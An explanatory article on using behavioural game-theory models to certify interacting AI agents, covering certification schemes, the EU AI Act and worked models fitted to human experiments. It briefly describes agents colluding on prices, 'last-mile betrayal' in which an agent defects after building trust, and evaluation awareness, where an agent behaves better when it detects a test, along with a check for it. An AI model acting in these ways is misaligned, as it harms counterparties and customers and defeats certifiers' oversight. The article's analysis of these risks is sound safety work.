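# Behavioural Game Theory and the Certification of Interacting AI Agents

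## What does it mean to certify AI agents that interact?

Behavioural game theory is the study of how players act when each one's outcome depends on what the others choose. It takes into account players' limited reasoning, social motives and tendency to err. Economists and psychologists built its models on laboratory experiments with people. Companies now use AI systems in similar situations, where the systems bargain, draw on shared resources, compete for customers and check one another's output. Someone has to certify these systems, and the game theory models might help because they predict how players will act together.

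Suppose three firms each use an AI purchasing agent to buy servers from the same two suppliers, North and South. Each firm tested its own agent before letting it spend money, and each agent kept to its budget, ignored instructions hidden in suppliers' emails and asked a person before signing anything large. North then cuts its price slightly, and all three agents switch to North within seconds. North's pricing software responds to the surge in demand by raising the price, so the agents all switch to South, where the same thing happens. No agent has broken a rule, but the firms end the day paying more than if they had kept their original suppliers.

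The case is invented, but *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop among consumers' agents shopping for insurance or energy. The Gradient Institute wrote the report for the Australian government. One side of the purchasing case already exists. According to the report, agents from the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, though the suppliers still use human negotiators.

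An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. It works in a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. Two purchasing agents that run on the same model can behave differently if their instructions or tools differ, so the unit that matters is the population, meaning the particular set of models, versions and settings that interact in a deployment. The population changes if one firm upgrades its model.

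Certification is a third party's attestation, based on evidence, that a system meets stated requirements under stated conditions. The third party, called the certifier, gathers or reviews the evidence and grants, limits or withdraws the certificate. The stated conditions determine when the certificate applies. For example, a certificate for a purchasing agent might hold for orders under $20,000 from named suppliers and lapse as soon as the firm changes the underlying model.

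### Three places where strategy enters

A choice is strategic when the best option depends on what someone else will choose. Certification involves strategic choices in three places, and each requires different evidence.

If the three firms bring their purchasing agents to one certifier, the certifier can test those agents against one another in one environment. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling all the agents as their owners will deploy them and running many rounds, because failures take time to build up. This requires a lot of testing, because the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents. Runs from identical starting points can also end differently, so the tester has to repeat each one many times. The agents also adapt to each other during the test. When they belong to separate firms, no firm can run the test alone, because none can inspect the others'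 agents or copy them into its own sandbox. The firms need a shared environment and a contract that requires all of them to take part.

Certified agents will also meet agents they were never tested with. A purchasing agent may bargain next spring with a supplier's agent that does not exist yet, so the certifier has to decide which opponents to simulate. Where no joint test is possible, Reid and colleagues suggest simulating a range of plausible counterparties, such as further copies of the firm's own agent, though they concede that this has less validity than testing with the real ones. Test results can also go out of date. A booking agent that passed in a marketplace with a handful of rivals may, six months later, be competing with dozens for the same scarce slots. Even counting the other agents is hard. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than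 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. Some firms will not know that their systems interact with outside agents, because this happens to a service built for human customers as soon as a customer sends an agent instead.

The certifier is also in a game with the parties it assesses. A developer wants the certificate and decides what to submit, what to repair and how closely to tune the agent to the expected test. The certifier decides how thoroughly to inspect, and inspection costs money. Game theorists typically model the core of this contest as an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to comply and another decides whether to pay for a check. Certification is harder if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. One check that Reid and colleagues list is to tell the agent in some runs that it is under evaluation and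 in others that it is live and unmonitored, keep everything else fixed, and compare its behaviour.

Good results in one of these settings do not carry over to the others. A purchasing agent that freely shares its demand forecasts may be what the three firms want among themselves, but a supplier's agent could easily exploit it. The certifier can also know different things in each setting. It can observe the players inside the population, but it has to make assumptions about strangers. When it deals with developers, its own choices change the evidence it sees.

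### What certificates cover in December 2026

Companies can already buy certification for their AI agents. One standard, AIUC-1, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the British standards body BSI carries out part of the audit. BSI's page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a combination of adversarial testing and structured audit that covers data privacy, security, safety, reliability and societal risks. In October 2026, the American accountants' institute joined the company in offering an assurance certification for business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A month later, the accounting-software firm BlackLine announced that it had become the first platform of its kind to earn AIUC-1 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

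BSI's description does not specify whether the adversarial tests ever set one customer's agent against another's. Reid and colleagues cite AIUC-1 for a control relevant to interaction, a shared log that participants can check for tampering, but they describe AIUC-1 as addressing that log within a single organisation. Such a log helps investigators after the agents have interacted, but it does not predict what the agents will do.

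*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a "Trust Certificate" for one version of a single agent, with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. The certificate refers to an operational envelope with five parts: the actions the agent may take, the subject areas it may work in, safety properties that must always hold, the regulations that bind it and its degree of autonomy. A record of the agent's behaviour complies if every step satisfies the first four. In a pilot across four regulated industries, the paper's method of generating test scenarios covered 48.3% of the relevant regulatory requirements, against 33.1% for a common alternative based on invented user profiles. Its lead over plain prompting was not statistically significant after correction.

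In the server example, all three purchasing agents comply with that definition, yet the price spiral still happens. Each agent took only permitted actions, in its permitted area, and broke no regulation. The definition covers only one agent's steps and treats other agents as part of the surroundings. Whoever writes the envelope could add a safety property about the group, such as "total orders to one supplier never exceed its stock", but no single agent could guarantee it, and the certifier would have to include the other agents to test it.

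European law is structured similarly. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated on 21 October 2026, most of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment earlier that year postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Companies that follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. One such standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the standards bodies are still drafting the rest. The European Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, which underlie most agents. It instead points companies to a Code of Practice, which carries no presumption of compliance.

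That code does list collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that developers must evaluate, as Nugteren notes in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Mila institute in Quebec. But each evaluation covers one model at a time, and Nugteren argues that it cannot detect dynamics that exist only when models interact. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse how their systems interact with others, but each provider does this separately, with no channel for pooling findings. Draft guidelines from May 2026 treat linked components that jointly serve one high-risk purpose as a single system. That rule would not cover our three purchasing agents, since they act for different firms and serve no common purpose.

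A provider could argue in its defence that nobody can test an agent against every possible partner. Nugteren accepts this but replies that, as multi-agent deployments become common, providers will sound less convincing when they call interaction risks unforeseeable. The brief instead asks for tests of behaviour under competition and under conflicting instructions, sandboxes shared by several providers, and an explicit statement wherever a provider has done no multi-agent testing. It also includes a proposal for certificates of an agent's properties, such as its tools and level of autonomy.

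Other bodies reached much the same conclusion in the same months. Reid and colleagues write that individually safe agents "do not necessarily compose into a safe multi-agent system", and they list the missing methods and standards for evaluating whole systems as an open problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026), which announces the results of a workshop held with the Brookings Institution, calls for evaluations of how agents behave with other systems, including conflict and collusion. The foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the notice for a follow-up seminar, lists the chair of the European committee that drafts the AI standards as a panellist, so the people who could close the gap know about it. Vendors have noticed it too, and in October Gillin (2026) reported one such product in *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents*.

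As evidence for this diagnosis, Nugteren cites a 2024 experiment that combined two models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. Together they produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. This shows that passing scores for individual models do not guarantee a passing score for the combination. However, the researchers were studying an adversary who combines models for misuse, so neither model was pursuing its own interests, and both models are now old. Reid and colleagues also report from their talks with industry that, as of mid-2026, firms rarely connected agents deliberately and often ran only one active agent at a time. The official reports describe an emerging risk, with few cases from the field so far.

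Behavioural game theory does not appear in any of the scheme descriptions or recommendations above, though some certifiers may still use it. Reid and colleagues borrow terms from classical game theory, such as "cheap talk" for a bargainer's unverifiable claims. They also advise simulating plausible counterparties but don't say how to judge which ones are plausible, and a behavioural model could provide that standard.

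### The vocabulary of games

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs, the numbers that say how much each player values each outcome. Cut the server market down to two buyers. Both place one order at the same moment, with North or with South. If they pick the same supplier, the price rises and neither saves anything. If they split, the one at North saves $3,000 and the one at South saves $1,000. In thousands of dollars, with Buyer 1's saving first:

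| | Buyer 2 picks North | Buyer 2 picks South |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 picks North | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Buyer 1 picks South | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Buyer 2 goes to North, Buyer 1's best response is South, and if Buyer 2 goes to South, it is North. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This game has two equilibria in which neither buyer randomises. In one, Buyer 1 goes to North and Buyer 2 goes to South, and in the other they swap.

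There is a third equilibrium, in which each buyer uses a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose Buyer 2 picks North with probability p. Buyer 1 then expects 3(1 − p) from North and p from South, and is indifferent between them when 3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 3/4. The same calculation applies with the buyers swapped. So if both independently pick North with probability 3/4, neither can do better by changing alone. They collide with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 5/8, and each saves $750 on average, less than even the worse-off buyer saves when they split.

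When players move in turn, game theorists use backward induction. They find the best choice at the last move, then the best choice at the move before it, assuming the last move will go that way, and so on back to the start. Suppose a contract covers exactly five deliveries. On the fifth, the supplier has no future business to protect and gains by shipping cheaper parts. The buyer can foresee this, so the supplier gains nothing from good conduct on the fourth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier delivery. Reid and colleagues describe a pattern they call last-mile betrayal, in which an agent builds up trust and defects when the stakes are highest. Strict backward induction with a known end does not predict this pattern, because it implies that trust would never form.

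Experimenters return again and again to a small set of games.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Both therefore defect in equilibrium, and both earn less than if they had cooperated.
- In a public goods game, each of n players decides how much of an endowment to pay into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies by a factor between 1 and n and shares equally among all. A selfish player pays nothing, because each coin returns less than a coin to the person who gave it, yet everyone would gain if everyone paid.
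- In the beauty contest, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, usually two-thirds. The only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0.
- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects, and after a rejection both get nothing. By backward induction a responder who cares only about money takes any positive amount, so the proposer offers the smallest one possible.
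- In a coordination game, players do best when their choices match, and more than one match will do, as when two firms' agents have to settle on a message format. Every match is an equilibrium, and the payoffs may give no reason to prefer one.

These games match fairly well the failures that certifiers worry about. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) sorts those failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination is failure in the coordination game, where agents do better by making the same choice, or in the server game, where they do better by making different ones. Conflict often has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game. Two sellers who could each undercut the other are also in a prisoner's dilemma, but if they "cooperate" by keeping prices high, they are colluding and their customers pay more. A certifier therefore cannot score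 cooperation as good in itself, and has to consider who is affected outside the game.

### Why an equilibrium is too little to go on

If a certifier could prove that the two purchasing agents will always reach an equilibrium, it would still not know whether they will never collide or will collide in five orders out of eight. Both are consistent with equilibrium, which rules out some behaviour but does not determine which of the remaining possibilities will occur.

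Repetition makes this worse. Sellers who meet day after day and care enough about future profits can sustain low prices, high prices or many patterns in between as an equilibrium, because each can punish tomorrow what the other does today. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, with no explicit channel between them. Those algorithms were not language models, but the case illustrates why knowing that agents will play an equilibrium is not enough to tell whether they will compete or collude.

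The other problem is that real players do not always reach an equilibrium. People in the beauty contest seldom name 0, and responders in the ultimatum game turn down small offers that would leave them better off. Software can fail for different reasons. Two copies of one purchasing agent, with the same instructions and no source of randomness, will reason identically and pick the same supplier every time. This is the worst outcome in the table, and it is not an equilibrium, because each copy would gain by switching alone. Different models may still be too similar to avoid this. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The evaluation tested answers to questions, not moves in a game, so it is only indirect evidence about the server market, but it is a reason not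 to assume that players choose independently.

Sometimes an observer cannot tell whether agents have reasoned badly and missed a better equilibrium or have settled into a bad one. In GovSim, a simulation that Reid and colleagues describe, language models share a resource, such as a fishery or pasture, that renews itself if they hold back. Given neutral instructions, they mostly exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Either problem could explain this result, but the remedies differ. Agents that reason badly need better reasoning or clearer instructions, while agents stuck in a bad equilibrium need different rules, such as quotas.

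Equilibrium play is also not a safe standard for a single agent. In a beauty contest, where the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins, the winning number is close to 20 if the other players average 30. An agent that names 0, the equilibrium choice, loses to one that predicts its opponents reasonably well. A certifier likewise needs to predict how often each outcome will occur with these particular players, given their mistakes and motives. Behavioural models offer such forecasts by relaxing part of the equilibrium assumption: level-k models limit how many steps ahead a player thinks, quantal response equilibrium lets players sometimes choose worse actions, and models of social preferences let players care about what the others get.

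## How do behavioural models turn a game into a prediction?

Nash equilibrium assumes that each player picks the best action given what they expect the others to do, and that everyone's expectations are correct. Economists who apply it usually also assume that players care only about their own money. Each behavioural model below replaces at least one of these assumptions with a more specific one and has a few parameters, which researchers estimate from people's choices. Once the parameters have values, the model gives a probability for every action in a game, which a tester can check against what players do.

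| Model | What it changes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k | Players expect everyone else to think exactly one step less than they do | The share of players at each level |
| Cognitive hierarchy | Players expect a mixture of all the lower levels | τ (tau), the average number of steps |
| Logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE) | Players make mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones | λ (lambda), the precision of choice |
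| Inequality aversion | Players dislike earning less than others, and may dislike earning more | α (alpha) and β (beta), the weights on being behind and ahead |
| Experience-weighted attraction | Players learn from earlier rounds | δ, φ and ρ (delta, phi and rho) for learning, and λ |

### Level-k

In a level-k model, a level-0 player does not reason strategically. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. If a(k) is the action of a level-k player and BR stands for "best response to", then

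a(k) = BR(a(k − 1)).

Players still choose well given their expectations, but those expectations are usually wrong. The modeller has to specify what level-0 players do, and usually assumes they pick at random.

In the two-thirds beauty contest, random guesses average 50. A level-1 player therefore names 2/3 × 50 = 33.3, a level-2 player names 2/3 × 33.3 = 22.2, and a level-3 player names 14.8. A level-k player names 50 × (2/3)^k, if the group is large enough that one guess barely moves the average. As k grows, the guesses approach the equilibrium of 0 but never reach it.

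In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran this contest with groups of 15 to 18 people for a prize of 20 German marks. In the first round the average guess was 36.73, and nobody guessed 0. Almost half the guesses were close to 33.3 or 22.2, and no more than about a tenth reflected three or more steps of reasoning. Two-thirds of 36.73 is 24.5, so a level-2 player, who guesses 22.2, would have come close to the target. When Nagel changed the fraction to one-half, the guesses fell, as the model predicts.

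However, a guess of 22.2 does not prove that someone reasoned in this way. Another player might notice that guessing above 66.7 never makes sense, assume that the others choose at random between 0 and 66.7, and also arrive at 22.2 by taking two-thirds of their expected average of 33.3.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed an experiment to separate such explanations. Each of 88 people played 16 guessing games with changing partners and no feedback, so they could not learn from earlier results. The two players in a game could have different limits and targets. Suppose one player must guess between 100 and 500 and aims for 0.7 times the partner's guess, while the partner must guess between 300 and 900 and aims for 1.5 times the first player's guess. At level 1, the first player expects the partner to average 600 and guesses 420.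 At level 2, the first player expects the partner to guess 1.5 × 300 = 450 and guesses 315. The first player's equilibrium guess is 500. Each way of reasoning produces a different sequence of guesses over the 16 games.

Of the 88 people, 43 matched one of these sequences exactly in at least seven games. Each game allowed between 200 and 800 whole-number guesses, so this many exact matches are very unlikely to happen by chance. Twenty of the 43 were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, and eight played the equilibrium. The exact matches also rule out carelessness as the main reason the 35 level-k players departed from equilibrium, because those players calculated accurately from a mistaken view of their partners.

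### Cognitive hierarchy

A level-3 player in the level-k model believes that everyone else is at level 2, which is odd, because most people are at lower levels. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. The proportion of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the lower groups but assumes that nobody else thinks as far as they do. Their belief about the share of level-h players, for h below k, is

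g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)].

They then best-respond to that mixture. Like level-k, the model keeps best responses and gives up correct expectations.

With τ = 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 13% at level 3. In the beauty contest, a level-1 player names 33.3 as before. A level-2 player believes 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and names two-thirds of that, 26.7. A level-3 player believes 28% are at level 0, 41% at level 1 and 31% at level 2, expects an average of 35.9, and names 23.9.

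| Level | Guess under level-k | Guess under cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

Choices at higher levels of the cognitive hierarchy level off just above 22, because players who reason further must still account for those who reason less. The model predicts an average of about 33.5 for the whole group. Camerer and colleagues report that group averages in such experiments typically fall between 20 and 35.

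They estimated τ separately for 24 sets of beauty contest data. The listed estimates have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30, although the paper's introduction gives 1.61 as the median. A further 60 estimates from other kinds of game have a median of 1.55, and half of them lie between 0.98 and 2.21. The paper suggests 1.5 as a reasonable guess for a new game.

Estimates of τ also vary with the players and the stakes. In ordinary contests with an equilibrium of 0, the estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for people around 80 years old, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In another version of the game, it roughly doubled when the researchers raised the stakes from $1 to $4. A certifier using the model would therefore need to estimate τ for the population and situation in question.

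Unlike equilibrium, the model also makes a definite prediction in coordination games. Suppose each player chooses between a safe action with a certain payoff of 0.4 and a risky one with a payoff of 1 if everybody takes it and 0 otherwise. "Everyone safe" and "everyone risky" are both equilibria. In a two-player game, a level-1 player expects the other to take the risk half the time, so the risky action has an expected payoff of 0.5 and the player takes it. With three players, the chance that both others take the risk is only a quarter, so the player chooses the safe action. Higher-level players make the same choices. With τ = 1.5, the model predicts that 89% of players take the risk in pairs and that 89% play safe in groups of three. In experiments with people, larger groups also tend to end up at the safe but worse outcome. If software agents behaved in the same way, a test with two agents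 would wrongly suggest that most agents would take the risk in a deployment with three.

### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, took the opposite approach. Their players have correct expectations but make mistakes. In the logit version, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b)),

where U(a) is the expected payoff from a and the sum runs over all available actions b. If λ is 0, the player chooses at random. As λ grows, choices depend more sharply on payoffs, and in the limit the player always takes the best action. The expected payoffs depend on how often the other players err, and their errors depend in turn on how often this player errs. An equilibrium is a set of probabilities that fits together, so that every player responds noisily, in line with the formula, to what the others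 really do.

A one-shot prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. The payoffs are the ones that Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, use for language models, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let q be the probability that each player cooperates. Cooperating earns 3q on average, and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + q, and the equilibrium value of q solves

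q = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 + q))).

Since q appears on both sides, a computer finds it by trial and error. q is about 0.34 at λ = 0.5 and about 0.10 at λ = 2. Nash equilibrium predicts no cooperation, while QRE allows any rate below one-half, and the rate falls as players become more precise.

*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) compares the model's predictions with how people played in two prisoner's dilemma experiments, where they met a new partner each round. In one experiment, a λ of 0.4 predicts about 15% cooperation, and people cooperated roughly 10 to 20% of the time. In the other, which had different payoffs, the same λ predicts a rate close to the observed 20 to 25%. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey warn that there is no general reason to expect one value of λ to carry over to different people and procedures. The value of λ also depends on the units of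 the payoffs, as Pechon-Elkins and Chun point out.

A third experiment has the same structure as the two-buyer server game, with the payoffs doubled. In equilibrium, each player picks the more attractive option 75% of the time. QRE with λ = 0.4 predicts about 60%, and people picked it 63% of the time. If pairs of buyers chose like this, independently of each other, their mistakes would save them money, because they would collide in about 53% of orders, compared with 62.5% in equilibrium.

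Critics have argued that a model with room for error can explain anything. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that QRE in its general form can match any pattern of behaviour in any simultaneous-move game, unless the modeller restricts the errors. For instance, a modeller could assume that a player usually overrates one bad action, and so predict that the player takes it as often as the data require. Goeree and colleagues reply that researchers nearly always assume errors that are independent and follow the same distribution for every action. No action then has a built-in advantage, so the worse of two actions must have a probability below one-half. They concede that, for a single prisoner's dilemma, QRE still has "some empirical content, but not much", so a serious test has to use the same λ in several games.

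People may both make mistakes and misjudge others. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) combines the two ideas in a model whose players choose noisily and underestimate how well others respond to payoffs. Cognitive hierarchy is a special case of this model. In the paper's experiments, players' choices were noisy but responded to payoffs, and in some games players also underestimated others in this way.

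### Inequality aversion

A player who turns down a small offer in the ultimatum game may be thinking perfectly clearly. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, kept rational choice and changed what players want. If player i earns x(i) and player j earns x(j), player i's utility is

U(i) = x(i) − α max(x(j) − x(i), 0) − β max(x(i) − x(j), 0).

The α term is the loss from being behind, and the β term is the loss from being ahead. With more than two players, each loss is an average over all the others. The authors assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and is no larger than α, which means that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. A player with α = 4 who is behind would pay a dollar to reduce the other's income by $1.25. The authors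 conclude from bargaining and public goods experiments that some people have an α this high.

In the ultimatum game, a responder who accepts a share s below one-half gets s − α(1 − 2s), and a responder who refuses gets 0. Refusing is better whenever s is less than α/(1 + 2α). A responder with α = 0.5 therefore refuses anything below 25%, and one with α = 4 refuses anything below 44%. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt review, most proposers offer between 40% and 50%, hardly anyone offers less than 20%, and responders often refuse low offers. We can infer little about the proposers' own sense of fairness from the offers alone, because a selfish proposer who expects low offers to be refused will also offer a lot.

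In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the other player cooperates. Cooperating gives both players 3, with no inequality. Defecting gives the player 5 and the other 0, which is worth 5 − 5β to the player. The player therefore cooperates if 3 is at least 5 − 5β, or equivalently if β is at least 0.4. If the other player defects, cooperating gives the player 0 and the other 5, which is worth −5α, while defecting is worth 1, so the player defects however much they dislike inequality.

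For players with a β above 0.4, the dilemma therefore becomes a coordination game, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Each player's choice depends on what they expect the other to do. A player with α and β both equal to 0.5 cooperates only if they think the other is at least 87.5% likely to cooperate, because a player who is exploited now dislikes falling behind as well as losing money.

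The mixture of players matters for the same reason. Fehr and Schmidt show that under some conditions a single selfish player can lead everybody else to stop contributing to a public good, even if the others care a lot about fairness. If players can punish each other, a few who dislike inequality can instead give a selfish majority a reason to contribute. Averaging the players' concern for fairness would hide both effects.

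### Telling a mistake from a motive

A cooperation rate alone does not show why players cooperate. Suppose the first player cooperates and the second would gain 2 points by defecting. A selfish but error-prone second player with λ = 0.5 cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. A population that never makes mistakes would also cooperate 27% of the time if 27% of its players had a β of at least 0.4 and the rest were selfish.

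The two populations react differently when the payoffs change. In the last row below, the experimenter compensates the first player for being exploited, raising that payoff from 0 to 4, and leaves the second player's payoffs unchanged.

| Game | Selfish players who err, λ = 0.5 | Error-free players, 27% with β ≥ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 27% | 27% |
| All payoffs multiplied by four | 2% | 27% |
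| Exploited player receives 4 | 27% | 0% |

When the payoffs are four times larger, a mistake loses a player four times as much, so mistakes become rare. Inequality-averse players behave as before, because the gain from defecting and the inequality it causes have grown by the same factor. Compensation does not change what the second player earns, so an error-prone player makes the same mistakes as without it. But defecting now leads to payoffs of 5 against 4, and this inequality is too small to deter anyone, since β would have to be 2 or more.

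The calculation holds λ fixed, but real players may concentrate harder when more is at stake, which would widen the gap in the second row. Real groups also contain both kinds of player. Even so, the example shows how a certifier could learn more by varying the payoffs than by repeating one game many times. A certifier who found 27% cooperation and attributed it to goodwill, when the cause was error, would overestimate how much the agents would cooperate on larger contracts.

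Limited reasoning is a third possible source of cooperation. In this dilemma, defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so under cognitive hierarchy everyone above level 0 defects. Level-0 players cooperate half the time, which gives a cooperation rate of about 11% in the simultaneous game if τ is 1.5.

### Learning from earlier rounds

The models so far describe a single decision, or behaviour that has already settled down. In 1999 Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho proposed experience-weighted attraction, which tracks how players change from round to round. Each action j has an "attraction" A, a score that rises when the action does well. After round t, the model updates the scores as follows:

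N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1

A(j, t) = [φN(t − 1)A(j, t − 1) + w(j)π(j, t)] / N(t).

Here π(j, t) is what action j earned in that round, or would have earned against the other players' actual moves. The weight w(j) is 1 for the action the player took and δ for every other action. N measures accumulated experience, φ controls how fast old attractions fade, and ρ controls how fast old experience fades. The player then chooses by the logit formula, with attractions in place of expected payoffs.

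The parameter δ distinguishes two older theories of learning. If δ is 0, players learn only from the payoffs they received, which psychologists call reinforcement. If δ is 1 (and ρ equals φ), they behave as if they form a belief from the others' past moves and use it to evaluate every action. Camerer and Ho's estimates for people were mostly around 0.5 for δ and between 0.8 and 1 for φ, so people seem to give some weight to what they might have earned, but less than to what they did earn.

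The server game shows what δ does. Suppose two buyers begin with no preference, both order from North and both save nothing. Each can see that South would have saved them $1,000, or 1 in the units of the table. Take a starting N of 1 and a ρ of 0, so that N stays at 1, and let λ be 1. South's attraction is now δ and North's is still 0. With δ = 0, each buyer stays at fifty-fifty. With δ = 0.5, each chooses South next time with probability 62%, and with δ = 1, 73%. The chance that they collide again is 50%, 53% and 61% respectively. Buyers who give more weight to the missed saving do worse, because both shift towards South. The same effect was stronger among the purchasing agents that all left North together.

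People's guesses in the beauty contest also change with experience. Nagel's groups played four rounds, and their guesses fell towards 0. The most common guess in each round was still about two steps below the previous round's average. The players had updated their starting point, but most were reasoning no further than before. A tester who saw only the falling guesses might easily mistake them for a sign of deeper reasoning.

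### Fitting a model and testing it

To estimate a parameter, researchers usually choose the value that makes the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose 100 people play the prisoner's dilemma above once each, and 34 cooperate. Each value of λ implies a cooperation rate q, and the probability of the data is proportional to q^34 × (1 − q)^66. Since such products are tiny, researchers work with the logarithm,

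log-likelihood = 34 ln q + 66 ln(1 − q).

A computer tries different values of λ to find the one that gives the highest log-likelihood. Here the best value is about 0.5, where q is 0.34 and the log-likelihood is −64.1. Tossing a coin for every prediction would score −69.3.

The good fit is not evidence that QRE is correct, because a suitable λ can reproduce any cooperation rate below 50%. Testing the model requires choices that were not used to fit it. Suppose the experimenter raises the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 7. With λ still at 0.5, the model predicts that cooperation will fall to 28%, and this prediction can be wrong. Researchers with only one dataset can use two-fold cross-validation, in which they fit the model on half the data, score it on the other half and then swap the halves. A model with too many parameters tends to overfit, meaning that it does well on the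 choices it was fitted to and badly on the rest.

Models that predict an action with certainty need adjusting, since a single unexpected choice gives them a likelihood of zero. For level-k, the standard fix is an error rate. In the version that *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models, a player above level 0 takes a best response with probability 1 − ε (epsilon) and one of the other actions with probability ε. For Nash equilibrium, Camerer and colleagues assigned a probability of 0.0001 to each action it rules out, so every such choice lowers the model's log-likelihood by about 9. In one of their data sets, the log-likelihood is −1,819 for Nash equilibrium and −274 for cognitive hierarchy, but much of that gap reflects the size of the penalty. The average squared gap between predicted and observed frequencies is a fairer comparison.

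The list of candidate types may also be wrong. Costa-Gomes and Crawford checked theirs by treating each person's 16 guesses as a rival "type". If several people's guesses resembled one another more than they resembled any theoretical type, the theory had probably missed a way of reasoning. The check found no important missing type. It supported most of the statistical fit's classifications at levels 1 and 2 and at equilibrium, but only one of the three at level 3. Claims that a player reasons three or more steps ahead therefore need particularly careful evidence.

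### How well the models predict people

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ from four of five sets of experiments, used it to predict the held-out fifth, and repeated this for each set. They also calculated how much a player would have gained by best-responding to each model's forecast. The last two columns below show that gain as a share of the most a player could have gained by knowing exactly how often people chose each action.

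| Experiments | Squared error, Nash | Squared error, cognitive hierarchy | Gain, Nash | Gain, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games, set A | 0.088 | 0.042 | 10% | 26% |
| Matrix games, set B | 0.204 | 0.034 | 39% | 71% |
| Matrix games, set C | 0.137 | 0.024 | 35% | 52% |
| Games with mixed equilibria | 0.039 | 0.022 | −4% | 35% |
| Market entry games | 0.005 | 0.005 | 3% | 17% |

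Cognitive hierarchy predicts much better than Nash equilibrium in the matrix games, where equilibrium often predicts that everyone will take the same action. Both models are accurate in the market entry games, where players decide whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. A player using the cognitive hierarchy forecast would have earned more than the participants did in all five sets, while following the Nash forecast would have lost money in one. But the player using the cognitive hierarchy forecast would still have missed between 29% and 83% of the possible gain.

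One fairly typical game from set C shows where the improvement comes from. The row player has an action that is best whatever the column player does, and 92% of row players took it. The column player should anticipate this and pick Left. Nash predicts that all column players will pick Left, but 36% picked Right, which is the better choice against someone who plays at random. Cognitive hierarchy predicts 45% for Right, because level-1 players assume the row player chooses at random. It predicts that only 82% of row players will take their best action, so Nash was closer for row players.

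The model also clearly fails in some games. In three of the matrix games, many people chose the equilibrium action even though no number of thinking steps leads to it. Camerer and colleagues left those games out when they estimated a common τ. In a two-player beauty contest, the lower number always wins, so anyone who thinks even one step should name 0. With τ = 1.5, the model predicts that about 78% of players will do so, but far fewer did in the experiments.

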